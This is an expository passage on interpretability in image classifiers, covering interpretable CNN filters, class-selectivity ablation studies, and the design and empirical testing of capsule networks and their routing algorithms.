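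The loss also made filters more exclusive to their categories. In VGG-16 networks that classified each VOC category separately, filters trained with the loss had an average peak response of 948.9 on their own category and 81.5 on the others, a ratio of about 12 to 1. Without the loss, the ratio was about 3 to 1. For VGG-S, the loss raised the ratio only from 2.3 to 3.1.

### What a high score leaves open

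Purity measures where a filter responds within an image, but not whether it responds to the same thing across images. Part interpretability does compare images, but it scores a filter only on the part it matches most often, so it can miss that the filter also matches another part. A filter that matches the head in 80% of images and no other part scores 0.8. A filter that matches the head in 80% of images and the torso in 70% also scores 0.8, although it is far less specific to one part. Reporting the score for the second-best part as well would distinguish the two filters.

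The labels are also coarse. For birds, Zhang and colleagues merged the torso, neck and wings into one part and the head, beak and eyes into another. A large part is easier to match, and a filter may match it for several reasons. Ordinary VGG-16 filters scored 0.723 when trained on all six categories with the softmax loss, close to the 0.770 of the interpretable filters trained on single categories. The interpretable version of the same softmax network did better, at 0.897, but the high baseline suggests that the test isn't very demanding.

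Zhang and colleagues named the filters by hand and assigned 75% of those in the horse network to the torso. In the cat network, they assigned 55.8% to the eyes and 32.7% to the nose and mouth. Such a layer may be modular in Ridgeway and Mozer's terms, but it is not compact, because many filters share a part. A person would have to check dozens of filters to learn whether the network has found a torso.

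Overlap with a part also doesn't prove that the classifier relies on it. The journal version tests how informative single filters are by classifying an image as a bird whenever one filter's peak exceeds a threshold. Averaged over filters, accuracy rose from 72.1% for ordinary VGG-16 filters to 82.4% for interpretable ones. This shows that the information is available in the filter, but the layers above may not use it. A causal test would switch off the filters for one part, or cover that part in the photograph, and measure how the classifier's output changes.

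### Should a filter serve only one class?

Researchers have run many such switching-off experiments, called ablations, on ordinary networks. They bear on the design's assumption that each filter should respond to a single category. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured the class selectivity of a unit as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

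where μ_max is its average response to its favourite class and μ_rest its average response to all the others. A filter that averages 14 for cats and 9 for everything else has a selectivity of 5/23, or 0.22. A filter that responds only to cats has a selectivity of 1.

"On the importance of single directions for generalization" reports an experiment that set one unit at a time to zero and measured the change in the network's test loss. If the network relied mainly on selective units, removing them should do the most damage. In a small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In an 11-layer CNN trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective filters tended to matter less. The paper also found no advantage for selective filters in a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet.

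Most of the negative correlation between selectivity and importance came from the early layers, and in later layers the two were unrelated. Since interpretable CNNs constrain only the top layers, these results suggest that the constraint is unnecessary there rather than harmful. Morcos and colleagues also point out that they measured selectivity only for classes. A filter for one part of one animal is selective for both the part and the class, and their experiment tests only its selectivity for the class.

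*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) partly defends selective units. It confirms that removing one unit barely affects overall accuracy, but finds that it significantly reduces accuracy on some classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also reports that some units matter for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none. Average accuracy over all classes can therefore hide a unit's importance to a few of them. However, in a review of this work, *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) notes that the class harmed by removing a unit is not always the one to which the unit responds most.

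Leavitt and Morcos also argue that ablation cannot settle the matter. It removes a unit from a network that has learned to work with it, and if several units carry the same information, removing any one of them does little. It also can't reveal whether the network needed selective units in the first place. They therefore controlled selectivity during training, with the loss

loss = cross-entropy − α · (mean selectivity).

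The mean is taken over the units in each convolutional layer, then over the layers. A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. Twenty networks were trained for each setting.

Discouraging selectivity cost little and sometimes helped:

- In ResNet18, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60% as mean selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the extra term.
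- In ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no effect on accuracy, and by a factor of 20 with a change of about 2%.
- In a network similar to VGG-16, also on CIFAR-10, a tenfold reduction cost about 1%.

Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest weight tested, and at α = 5 the accuracy of ResNet18 dropped to about 25%.

The networks might have kept the same selectivity despite the penalty by spreading it over combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combination of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed, perhaps because they are so close to the output. This weakens the case against interpretable CNNs a little, as their constraint applies only to those layers. But when Leavitt and Morcos restricted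 the extra term to the final three layers, the results were qualitatively similar.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from these experiments that class selectivity in single neurons may be a misleading guide to how networks function. The designers of interpretable CNNs mainly aim to make a network easier to read, and they accepted in advance that this might reduce its accuracy. The paper's conclusion would be a serious objection to their work if they claimed that good networks need selective filters. Leavitt and Morcos would predict the drops in accuracy on single categories.

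The gains on several categories are harder to reconcile with their results. The two sets of experiments differ in many ways, including the pretraining, the cropped photographs, the small number of classes and the extra layer. Timing may also matter, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds that selectivity is important for learning during the first passes through the data. This fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation for their gains and their later decision to make the filter loss strongest at the start of training.

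The evidence on robustness is also mixed. According to the same 2023 paper, later work by Leavitt and Morcos found that encouraging selectivity protects a network against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse in their bird classifiers. The average change needed to fool VGG-M was 0.00302 for the ordinary network and 0.00243 for the interpretable one. The difference was much smaller for VGG-16 (0.00293 against 0.00280). They attribute the interpretable networks' lower robustness to the loss of texture information.

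### Readability depends on the choice of axes

Selectivity and part interpretability both describe single units, but a layer can carry the same information with different units. Rotating the units, for example, loses no information but lowers the number of visual concepts that single units match. *Network Dissection* also tested partial rotations of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, by raising the rotation matrix Q to a power α between 0 and 1. The number of matching concepts fell as the rotation increased. It would have stayed about the same if every direction in the layer were equally meaningful.

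*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* tested whether a network can also learn from rotated units. It froze the lower layers of AlexNet and retrained the upper layers from fresh weights, once on the original units and once on the rotated ones. Performance improved by a similar amount in both cases. The paper concludes that interpretability has to be measured separately from the ability to classify.

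A network can therefore lose its readable units without losing accuracy. The reverse may not always be possible, since there may be no rotation that gives every unit a single meaning, particularly if the layer represents more concepts than it has units. But the experiment suggests that readability need not bring a fixed loss of accuracy. Besides choosing axes, interpretable CNNs delete secondary responses and reserve each filter for one category, which changes what the layer can pass on. These restrictions are a more plausible cause of the higher error rates on single categories than readability in general.

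### Separating meanings without changing the network

*DUNE* avoids the loss of accuracy by splitting each mixed unit of a trained network into subunits that add up to the original. It takes the image regions that activate the unit most strongly and computes how much each unit in the layer below contributed to each response. It then clusters regions with similar contributions, and each cluster should correspond to one concept. Each cluster gets its own subunit, and DUNE divides the original unit's weights among the subunits.

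Suppose a unit responds to dogs and violins, with weights of 4 from a unit for fur, 3 from a unit for strings and 2 from a unit for brightness. Brightness contributes equally to both responses. The unit is split into a dog subunit with weights (4, 0, 1) and a violin subunit with weights (0, 3, 1). These weights add up to the original (4, 3, 2), so the two subunits together always produce the original value.

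In a test on DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network, the split left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged, at 84.29% compared with 84.3% before. Sparse autoencoders and other methods that learn an approximate replacement for a layer lost up to 7 percentage points. One score measures how similar the images that most activate a unit are to each other, and DUNE raised its average from 36.2 to 64.85. A second score, which rose from 10.49 to 34.09, measures how well a description of one concept predicts a unit's responses to all the test images, including weak responses. The second score is a stricter test than part interpretability, which uses only the strongest 0.5% of responses.

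The subunits also passed a causal test. In a model that captions photographs, suppressing the subunits for a concept such as cake removed that concept from the caption. At several rates of removal, more of the caption's other concepts remained than when the researchers suppressed the original neurons or sparse autoencoder features.

These scores are not comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, because the networks, data and measures all differ. DUNE splits each unit separately, so subunits of different units may represent the same concept, and their outputs are dense and sometimes negative. Its main limitation is that the next layer still receives the sum of these outputs, although the split makes it easier to see what went into a mixed unit. *MonoQPM* (2026) also splits polysemantic neurons into concepts, but it makes its predictions from the separate concepts.

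## How does a capsule network represent parts, poses and wholes?

The feature map of an interpretable filter shows where a cat's head is, but not its size or tilt. A capsule is a group of neurons with a joint output vector, which can represent all three. The vector encodes whether an entity, such as a head or a handwritten digit, is present, along with its pose and other properties, such as stroke thickness. The network recognises a whole by checking whether the poses of its parts fit together.

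### Why keep the pose?

Most CNNs contain pooling layers, which split each feature map into small regions and typically pass on only the largest response in each. The output is the same wherever in the region that response occurs, so small shifts do not disturb the classifier. After several such layers, however, little information remains about exactly where a part is. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang introduced capsules in *Transforming Auto-encoders* (2011) to avoid this loss. They point out that recognising a particular person's face requires the precise spatial relation between features such as the nose and the mouth. The survey *Learning with Capsules* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues, 2022) describes a related failure, the "Picasso problem", in which networks often classify a picture as a face even when the eyes, nose and mouth are in the wrong places.

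An output is invariant if it stays the same when the view of an object changes, and equivariant if it changes by a corresponding amount. A capsule should combine an invariant signal that an entity is present with an equivariant pose. The relation between a mouth and its face does not depend on the viewpoint, so fixed weights can store it. The poses of the mouth and the face relative to the viewer change with the viewpoint, so the neurons' outputs should represent them.

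Suppose the centre of a face lies 3 units above the mouth and 1 unit above the tip of the nose. A mouth at (5, 2) predicts a face at (5, 5), and a nose at (5, 4) predicts the same. The predictions agree, so there is probably a face. If the whole picture moves 4 units to the right, both predictions become (9, 5) and still agree. If the nose alone moves to (2, 4), it predicts a face at (2, 5), and the predictions no longer agree.

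Matrices extend this test to rotation, scale and shear. If T_A is the pose of the mouth and T_AC is the fixed relation between mouth and face, the product T_A·T_AC predicts the pose of the face. Computer graphics uses the same kind of multiplication to place the parts of an object in a scene.

### Capsules that learn from known shifts

The lowest capsules have to extract poses from pixels. The transforming autoencoder of 2011 learns to do this from pairs of images. It receives an image and a shift (Δx, Δy) and is trained to output the shifted image. Each capsule computes two numbers, x and y, and the probability p that its entity is present. The network adds the shift to x and y, uses the result to draw the capsule's contribution to the new image, and multiplies this contribution by p. The output can match the shifted image only if x and y follow the entity's position.

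In a demonstration with 30 capsules, Hinton and colleagues shifted handwritten digits by up to two pixels in each direction, and the capsules' x and y values moved by the right amounts. For rotation, scaling and shearing, they replaced x and y with a 3 × 3 matrix and multiplied it by the known transformation. They argue that the method can force a capsule to represent any property the experimenter can change in a known way. For example, if the experimenter scales the brightness of every pixel, one output can learn to represent brightness.

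The known transformation specifies which property each output should represent, so it is a form of supervision, even though nobody labels the entities. The 2017 capsule network learns without this transformation.

### The layers of the 2017 network

Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, wanted the network to build a tree of parts and wholes for each image. Every active capsule is a node in the tree, and a procedure called routing finds its parent in the layer above. Their network for handwritten digits has the following layers:

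| Layer | Structure | Output for a 28 × 28 image |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 256 filters of 9 × 9 pixels, with ReLU | 256 feature maps of 20 × 20 |
| Primary capsules | 32 types of capsule at each position of a 6 × 6 grid | 1,152 vectors of 8 numbers |
| Digit capsules | One capsule for each digit, connected to every primary capsule | 10 vectors of 16 numbers |
| Decoder, for reconstruction | Three fully connected layers | A 28 × 28 image |

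The network uses routing only between the primary and digit capsules, so the tree has just two levels, one for fragments of a digit and one for the whole digit. The grid position of an active primary capsule gives the rough location of a fragment. In a digit capsule, the values in the vector must encode the location instead.

The length of a capsule's output vector represents the probability that its entity is present, and the vector's direction represents the entity's properties. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the network passes the capsule's total input **s** through a "squashing" function:

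**v** = (‖**s**‖² / (1 + ‖**s**‖²)) · (**s** / ‖**s**‖).

The first factor sets the new length, and the second keeps the direction of **s**. A total input of length 0.1 shrinks to about 0.01, while lengths of 1 and 3 become 0.5 and 0.9.

### Routing by agreement

Each primary capsule i makes a prediction for each digit capsule j by multiplying its own output **u**_i by a learned weight matrix:

**û**_j|i = W_ij **u**_i.

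There are 11,520 such matrices, one for every pair of primary and digit capsules, with about 1.5 million weights in total. A coupling coefficient c_ij determines how much of the prediction reaches digit capsule j, whose total input is

**s**_j = Σ_i c_ij **û**_j|i.

The network calculates the coupling coefficients anew for every image, both in training and in use. It starts with a score b_ij of zero for each pair of capsules and repeats these steps, usually three times:

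1. Turn each primary capsule's scores into couplings that add up to 1: c_ij = exp(b_ij) / Σ_k exp(b_ik).
2. Compute each digit capsule's total input **s**_j and squash it to obtain **v**_j.
3. Add the agreement between prediction and output, measured by their scalar product, to the score: b_ij ← b_ij + **û**_j|i · **v**_j.

A primary capsule sends more of its output to the digit capsules that match its predictions and, because its couplings add up to 1, less to the others. Sabour and colleagues expected this competition to help with overlapping digits, since a stroke that one digit accounts for contributes less to the other digits.

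A small example has two lower capsules and two higher ones, A and B. Both lower capsules predict (1, 0) for A, but one predicts (0, 1) for B and the other predicts (0, −1). In the first round all couplings are 0.5. A's total input is (1, 0), which squashing shortens to (0.5, 0), while the two predictions for B cancel out. Each prediction for A has a scalar product of 0.5 with A's output, so each lower capsule's score for A rises to 0.5 and its coupling to A becomes exp(0.5) / (exp(0.5) + 1), or 0.62.

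| Round | Coupling to A | A's total input | A's output length | Coupling to B | B's output length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1.24 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0 |

After three rounds, each lower capsule still sends a quarter of its output to B, so the result only approximates a tree, in which every part would have exactly one parent. With more rounds, the coupling to A would approach 1 and A's length would approach 0.8.

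Sabour and colleagues chose three rounds after measuring how much the scores changed. Late in training, the average change was 0.007 in the second round and 0.00001 in the fifth. They also observed that networks with more rounds tended to overfit the training data.

### The two losses

The margin loss trains the lengths of the digit capsules. For digit k it is

L_k = T_k · max(0, 0.9 − ‖**v**_k‖)² + 0.5 · (1 − T_k) · max(0, ‖**v**_k‖ − 0.1)²,

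where T_k is 1 if the digit is present and 0 otherwise. The capsule of a digit in the image should have a length of at least 0.9, and the others should stay below 0.1. The factor of 0.5 keeps the many absent digits from shrinking all the vectors early in training. Each digit has a separate loss, so an image can contain several different digits.

If A in the example is the correct digit, the loss is about 0.04. If B is correct, it is about 0.98, mostly because B has a length of zero. Even with perfect routing, A could not reach a length of 0.9, because that requires a total input of length 3 and the two predictions add up to only 2. Training would have to lengthen the predictions or bring more lower capsules into agreement.

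The reconstruction loss is meant to make the digit capsules describe the digit as well as detect it. During training, the network sets every digit capsule except the correct one to zero and passes the result to a decoder, which tries to redraw the image. The decoder's layers have 512, 1,024 and 784 units, according to *Routing Towards Discriminative Power of Class Capsules* (Yang, Li and Yu, 2021). The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the original and redrawn pixels, multiplied by 0.0005 so that it does not dominate the margin loss. For the decoder to redraw a particular 5, the capsule's 16 numbers need to include information such as the digit's slant and thickness.

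### Why single dimensions need not have a meaning

Neither loss requires each of the 16 numbers to represent a single property. The rotation argument from *Network Dissection* applies to these numbers too. Suppose we replace every matrix W_ij that leads to digit capsule j with QW_ij, where Q is a rotation matrix. All the predictions for that capsule rotate together, and so do its total input and its output. Their lengths and scalar products do not change, so the routing and the margin loss stay the same. The decoder can undo the rotation in the weights of its first layer, so the reconstruction does not change either.

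Squashing rescales a capsule's whole vector by an amount that depends only on its length, so it treats all directions alike, unlike the ReLU in ordinary networks, which acts on each neuron separately and so gives single neurons a special role. Whether single dimensions of a capsule become readable therefore depends on the initial weights and the optimiser. The design tries to separate entities by giving each its own capsule, but it does not separate the properties inside a capsule. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues argue more generally that nothing constrains the poses a capsule network learns to be interpretable geometric quantities.

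### What capsules assume about images

A capsule has only one vector, so it can describe only one entity at a time. This design assumes that each location contains at most one entity of the type that the capsule represents, which Sabour and colleagues call "a very strong representational assumption". The digit network therefore cannot represent two 5s in the same image. Hinton and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that this was a serious weakness. They proposed letting the lowest capsules cover very small regions and using larger regions only for complex entities, which occur less densely, but two copies of the same entity can still fall into the same small region.

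The design also assumes that a matrix can express the relation between a part and its whole. This holds for a rigid object if the capsules represent pose in a suitable form, because a change of viewpoint then multiplies the poses by a matrix. It is less plausible for a walking cat, whose legs have no fixed position relative to its body. Each part also has to predict the whole on its own, but some parts provide too little information. For example, a round dot looks the same at every angle, so its appearance doesn't show how far the object has turned.

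Capsule networks treat agreement between predictions as evidence that a whole is present, because unrelated parts are unlikely to agree by chance on many numbers at once. In the 2017 network, however, a long vector does not always mean agreement. One prediction of length 2 produces the same total input as two matching predictions of length 1, and the weight matrices can make predictions longer.

Yang and colleagues find two further assumptions in the routing procedure. The first is that couplings are never negative, so they argue that a part cannot count as evidence against a whole. This is only partly right, because a prediction can point in the opposite direction and cancel others, as happened to B in the example. The second, more serious assumption is that the currently active digit capsules are correct. Routing strengthens the connections to them, so if the wrong digit has an early lead,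 which is likely when training has just begun, routing increases that lead.

Finally, the network should be able to model everything in the image. The couplings of each primary capsule add up to 1, so even a capsule that responds to the background has to send its output to some digit. For colour photographs, Sabour and colleagues added a "none of the above" option to the routing. They still found that capsules do better when the network can model the clutter, and partly attributed their weaker results on these images to the varied backgrounds.

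### Matrix capsules with EM routing

In *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*, Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018) list three defects of their earlier design. It uses the length of the pose vector as a probability, which requires the squashing function. Its measure of agreement, which they describe as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, hardly distinguishes good agreement from very good agreement, since the cosines of 5° and 1° both round to 1.00. It also needs large weight matrices, with 256 weights between two capsules when each pose is a vector of 16 numbers.

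In the new design, every capsule has a 4 × 4 pose matrix M and a separate activation a, the probability that the entity is present. Lower capsule i's vote for the pose of higher capsule j is V_ij = M_i W_ij, where W_ij is also a 4 × 4 matrix and so has only 16 weights.

The network then searches for clusters of similar votes with a version of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting several Gaussians (bell curves) to data. Each higher capsule has its own Gaussian, with a mean μ_h and a standard deviation σ_h for each of the 16 components h of the pose. At first, every lower capsule divides its vote equally among the higher ones. Routing then alternates between two steps, normally for three rounds.

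In the M-step, each higher capsule computes the mean and the spread of the votes assigned to it. R_ij is the share of lower capsule i that goes to higher capsule j, multiplied by i's activation. The mean becomes the higher capsule's pose, and its activation is

a_j = logistic(λ · [β_a − Σ_h (β_u + log σ_h) · Σ_i R_ij]).

The logistic function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training sets β_a and β_u, while λ increases from round to round on a fixed schedule. The formula compares the lengths of two descriptions of the lower capsules' poses. The first describes each pose separately, using a fixed length for each, and the second describes the poses as deviations from a shared prediction. A tight cluster makes the second description shorter and activates the capsule. If two equally weighted votes on one component are 0.9 and 1.1, log σ is −2.3. If they are 0.99 and 1.01, it is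 −4.6, so closer agreement further raises the activation.

In the E-step, the network reassigns the votes. The share of lower capsule i that goes to j becomes

R_ij = a_j p_ij / Σ_k a_k p_ik,

where p_ij is the probability density of i's vote under j's Gaussian. A vote near the centre of a tight, active cluster goes mostly to that cluster.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues describe a weakness in this procedure. If only one vote is assigned to a higher capsule, the spread is zero and the fit looks infinitely good, even though one vote can't show agreement. A later method, variational Bayes routing, prevents this by placing prior distributions on the means and spreads.

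The 2018 network also has more levels. A convolutional layer feeds a layer of primary capsules, followed by two convolutional capsule layers and a final layer with one capsule per class. Routing takes place between each capsule layer and the next. Capsules of the same type use the same matrices at every position when they vote for the final classes. To preserve location, the network adds each capsule's row and column to two elements of its vote.

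The addition of coordinates encourages two elements of the pose to represent position, but nothing similar fixes the others. The loss depends only on the activations of the final capsules:

L = Σ_{i≠t} max(0, m − (a_t − a_i))²,

where t is the correct class and the margin m rises from 0.2 to 0.9 during training. It trains the poses only through their effect on agreement. Hinton and colleagues are careful on this point and write that the matrix "could learn to represent" the relation between the entity and the viewer.

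### What the original routing procedure minimises

Another complaint in the 2018 paper was that squashing rules out any sensible objective function for the routing rounds to minimise. Without one, it is unclear what the rounds achieve or whether they converge. Wang and Liu partly answered this in *An Optimization View on Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* with an objective that combines a clustering loss with a penalty for moving the couplings far from their previous values.

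Ye, Li and Shen (2025), in *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules*, derive an objective for the original procedure as it stands:

Ψ = −Σ_j ψ(‖**s**_j‖), with ψ(z) = z − arctan z.

The slope of ψ is z² / (1 + z²), which is the length that squashing gives to a vector of length z. Adding the agreement to the scores is therefore a form of gradient descent on Ψ. Ye and colleagues prove that each round reduces Ψ by at least the sum of the squared changes in the couplings. In the example with A and B, Ψ falls from −0.21 to −0.35 and then −0.52 over the three rounds, and would approach −0.89 with further rounds.

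The function Ψ is concave, curving downwards like a dome, so its lowest value over the permitted couplings is at a corner, where each lower capsule sends all its output to a single parent. Continued routing therefore pushes the couplings towards 0 or 1, which Ye and colleagues call polarisation. When they ran the procedure on random predictions for more than five rounds, some higher capsules shrank to zero. In a run of 20 rounds with two-dimensional vectors, one of four higher capsules shrank to zero and the other three came close to length 1.

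A tree requires some of this polarisation, since each part should have one parent. But the proof shows only that the procedure converges, not that it assigns parts to the right parents. Ψ falls whenever the total inputs become longer, even if the resulting wholes are not in the image, and a concave function can have many corners that are only local minima. Stopping after three rounds limits the polarisation but also leaves each part divided among several wholes.

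### Objects that predict their parts

*Stacked Capsule Autoencoders* (Kosiorek, Sabour and colleagues, 2019) reversed the direction of prediction, so that objects predict the poses of their parts. The network needs no routing rounds or class labels.

One stage of the model finds the parts. For handwritten digits it has 24 part capsules, each with a learned template of 11 × 11 pixels. An encoder network takes the image and gives each part capsule a probability of being present and a pose of six numbers, which describe rotation, translation, scale and shear. The model transforms each template according to its pose and combines the results into a new image. Training makes the new image as similar as possible to the original, and the templates come to resemble pen strokes.

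Here, as in the transforming autoencoder, the architecture gives the pose a geometric meaning. The pose's numbers control how the template is transformed, so the model cannot use them to encode arbitrary mixtures of properties. The architecture does not determine what each template depicts.

The other stage groups the parts into objects. A second encoder looks at all the parts together and gives each of 24 object capsules a presence a_k, a feature vector and a matrix OV_k, which describes the object's pose relative to the viewer. From the feature vector, a small network computes a matrix OP_k,m for the position of part m within the object. The object's prediction for the part's pose is the product OV_k · OP_k,m. The probability of the observed pose **x**_m is then a weighted average over all objects:

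p(**x**_m) = Σ_k w_k,m · N(**x**_m | OV_k OP_k,m).

N is a Gaussian centred on the prediction, and the weight w_k,m is large if the object is present and probably has this part. Training raises the probability of the parts that the other stage found. The formula assumes that each part comes from a single object, so the encoder has to learn the grouping that routing previously computed for each image.

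This arrangement relaxes two earlier assumptions. The encoder receives all the parts at once, so no part has to determine the pose of the whole by itself. Because OP_k,m depends on the feature vector, the relation between part and whole can vary from image to image, which lets the model represent objects that bend or change shape. But each object capsule still represents only one object, and the model can use each part capsule only once per image.

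Without further constraints, the model tends either to use all its capsules for every image or to use the same few each time. Kosiorek and colleagues therefore add a loss that controls how many object capsules are active. For K capsules, C classes and a batch of B images, it is

L = (1/B) Σ_b (û_b − K/C)² + (1/K) Σ_k (ū_k − B/C)²,

where û_b is the total presence of all object capsules in image b and ū_k is the total presence of capsule k across the batch. With 24 capsules and ten kinds of digit, about 2.4 capsules should be active in each image, and each capsule should be active in about a tenth of the images. The model never sees a label, but this loss does require the number of classes and assumes that they are equally common.

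## Do capsules find parts, poses and wholes when they are tested?

In 2017, capsule networks beat the convolutional networks that Sabour and colleagues built for comparison on handwritten digits. Sabour and colleagues explained this success by proposing that capsules represent parts with their poses and that routing assembles the parts into wholes. Later experiments mostly count against this explanation. Routing helps to separate overlapping digits but does little for other tasks, and researchers who searched inside trained networks found hardly any sign of a tree of parts and wholes.

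### The original results

The error rates below come from MNIST, which has 10,000 test images of single digits, and from a harder set in which two digits overlap. With one round of routing, all couplings are still equal, so the one-round networks show how capsules perform without routing.

| Network | Reconstruction loss | Error on MNIST (%) | Error on overlapping digits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | – | 0.39 | 8.1 |
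| Capsules, one round | No | 0.34 | – |
| Capsules, three rounds | No | 0.35 | – |
| Capsules, one round | Yes | 0.29 | 7.5 |
| Capsules, three rounds | Yes | 0.25 | 5.2 |

On MNIST's 10,000 test images, the best capsule network made about 25 mistakes and the CNN made 39, although the CNN had 35.4 million weights and the capsule network had 8.2 million. Routing contributed little to this difference. Without the reconstruction loss, three rounds of routing were no better than one, and with it, three rounds made about four fewer mistakes than one.

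Routing mattered much more for overlapping digits. Sabour and colleagues made 60 million training images by laying one digit over another from a different class, with the boxes around the two digits overlapping by 80% on average. The network's answer was the two digits with the longest capsules. Three rounds of routing cut the error by 2.3 percentage points compared with one round, which is most of the advantage over the CNN. The decoder could also redraw each digit separately from its own capsule. When shown a 5 and a 0 in one example, it could not draw a 7 from the capsule for 7, which suggests that the network had already assigned all the strokes to the two digits present. These pictures are selected examples, so they don't measure how reliably the network separates digits.

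A third test used affNIST, a set of MNIST digits with small random rotations, shears, shifts and changes of scale. Sabour and colleagues trained the capsule network and the CNN only on shifted digits. They stopped training the capsule network early, when its accuracy on shifted digits (99.23%) roughly matched the CNN's (99.22%), so that a difference on affNIST would reflect robustness and not better digit recognition overall. The capsule network classified 79% of the affNIST digits correctly, and the CNN classified 66% correctly.

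The results on photographs were mixed. On smallNORB, which shows a few kinds of object from many angles, the capsule network's error of 2.7% matched the best methods of the time. On CIFAR-10, seven capsule networks combined had an error of 10.6%, about the same as the first CNNs tried on these images. A single network does much worse. Harilal and Patil (2022), in *Effectiveness of the Recent Advances in Capsule Networks*, measured an error of 25.5% for the 2017 design on CIFAR-10.

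### Routing against equal and random couplings

If routing finds the right whole for each part, then a network should get worse when something arbitrary replaces it. Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019), in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, made this comparison for five routing algorithms. They extracted features with ResNet-34, a residual network of 34 layers, and added a capsule layer on top. In one control all couplings were equal and never changed. In the other, the network drew each coupling at random between 0.8 and 1.2. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 in per cent, averaged over three runs:

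| Algorithm | Equal couplings | Random couplings | Three rounds | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing by agreement (2017) | 90.86 | 91.09 | 88.41 | 86.49 |
| EM routing | 93.03 | 93.17 | 92.56 | 92.35 |
| Wang and Liu's version | 93.39 | 93.31 | 93.16 | 92.32 |
| Group-equivariant routing | 91.36 | 91.27 | 91.51 | 90.29 |
| Attention-based routing | 93.20 | 93.08 | 70.27 | 42.57 |

Only group-equivariant routing beat both controls, by 0.15 points, which is well within the variation between runs. None of the algorithms beat both controls on smallNORB, which tests changes of viewpoint, where they should have had the clearest advantage. Paik and colleagues also trained networks on digits turned by up to 30° and tested them on digits turned by any angle. Accuracy was 59.07% with routing by agreement and 61.68% with equal couplings. When digits were moved from the centre of the image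 to random positions, accuracy was 96.36% with routing and 99.02% with equal couplings.

Trained networks did not seem to need the routing they had trained with. On smallNORB, networks trained with three rounds of routing by agreement scored 91.11% with routing at test time and 91.39% when equal couplings replaced it. On MNIST, Paik and colleagues compared the digit capsule with the largest activation before routing and the one that received the strongest couplings afterwards. Both were correct for 95.75% of the images, and only one of them was correct for another 1.75%. Routing therefore seldom changed the answer that the first, equal couplings had produced.

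Polarisation of the couplings, which Ye and colleagues later derived mathematically, is a plausible cause of the decline between three and ten rounds. After ten rounds, most couplings were close to 0 and a few were close to 1, so the network assigned each capsule to one parent whether or not the evidence was clear.

The experiment has a weakness that Paik and colleagues do not discuss. For three of the five algorithms, including routing by agreement, the network averaged its feature maps over all positions before they reached the capsules. Little of the location information that capsules need to check whether parts are in the right places can have survived. But EM routing and group-equivariant routing did receive the positions, and routing did not help them either. Paik and colleagues also tried a shallow feature extractor and stacks of two to five capsule layers, again without improvement.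 A more important limit is that all their images show a single object. Competition between wholes for the same parts matters most when objects overlap, which is where Sabour and colleagues found the largest benefit.

### Five components, two tasks

Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) tested both situations in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*. They identified five components that distinguish the 2017 design from an ordinary CNN and switched each on or off. For affNIST, they started from a simplified capsule network without routing, in which all lower capsules share one set of matrices. For overlapping digits, they started from the original design. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

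| Component | affNIST, with | affNIST, without | Overlapping digits, with | Overlapping digits, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 90.07 | 93.55 | 93.26 | 90.07 |
| Separate matrices for each lower capsule | 80.49 | 93.55 | 93.26 | 86.44 |
| Squashing | 93.55 | 80.42 | 93.26 | 87.24 |
| Margin loss (without it, cross-entropy) | 93.55 | 94.67 | 93.26 | 91.19 |
| Reconstruction loss | 93.55 | 93.49 | 93.26 | 90.17 |

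Routing raised accuracy on overlapping digits by about three points, which agrees with the original results, and lowered it by more than three points on affNIST. Gu and colleagues attribute the improvement to greater modelling capacity, because accuracy on the training images also rose, from 90.28% to 94.03%. But that rise fits the original explanation equally well, since a network that assigns strokes to the right digits would also do better on its training images.

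On affNIST, the separate matrices did far more harm than any other component. Sabour and colleagues had argued that the matrices store the relation between a part and its whole in a form that "automatically generalizes to novel viewpoints". But in their network every lower capsule has its own matrices, even capsules of the same type at neighbouring grid positions, so what the network learns about a stroke in one place does not carry over to the same stroke a few pixels away. The simplified network can use what it learns at every position, and its accuracy on the transformed digits is 13 percentage points higher.

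An even simpler network did better still. Gu and colleagues took the two convolutional layers of the capsule network, averaged each feature map over all positions and added one output layer. This CNN reached 94.11% on affNIST with 5.3 million weights, compared with 79% for the original capsule network with 13.5 million. It does well because the averaging discards the locations that capsules were supposed to preserve. The same averaging hurts on overlapping digits, where this CNN performed significantly worse than the capsule network. A different CNN, with fully connected layers instead of averaging and filters as large as the capsule network's, reached 97.11% on that task, compared with 95.18% for the capsule network. Gu and colleagues concede that no single CNN beat the capsule network on everything, so their experiments show that capsules are unnecessary for each task, but not that one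 ordinary CNN can replace them on both.

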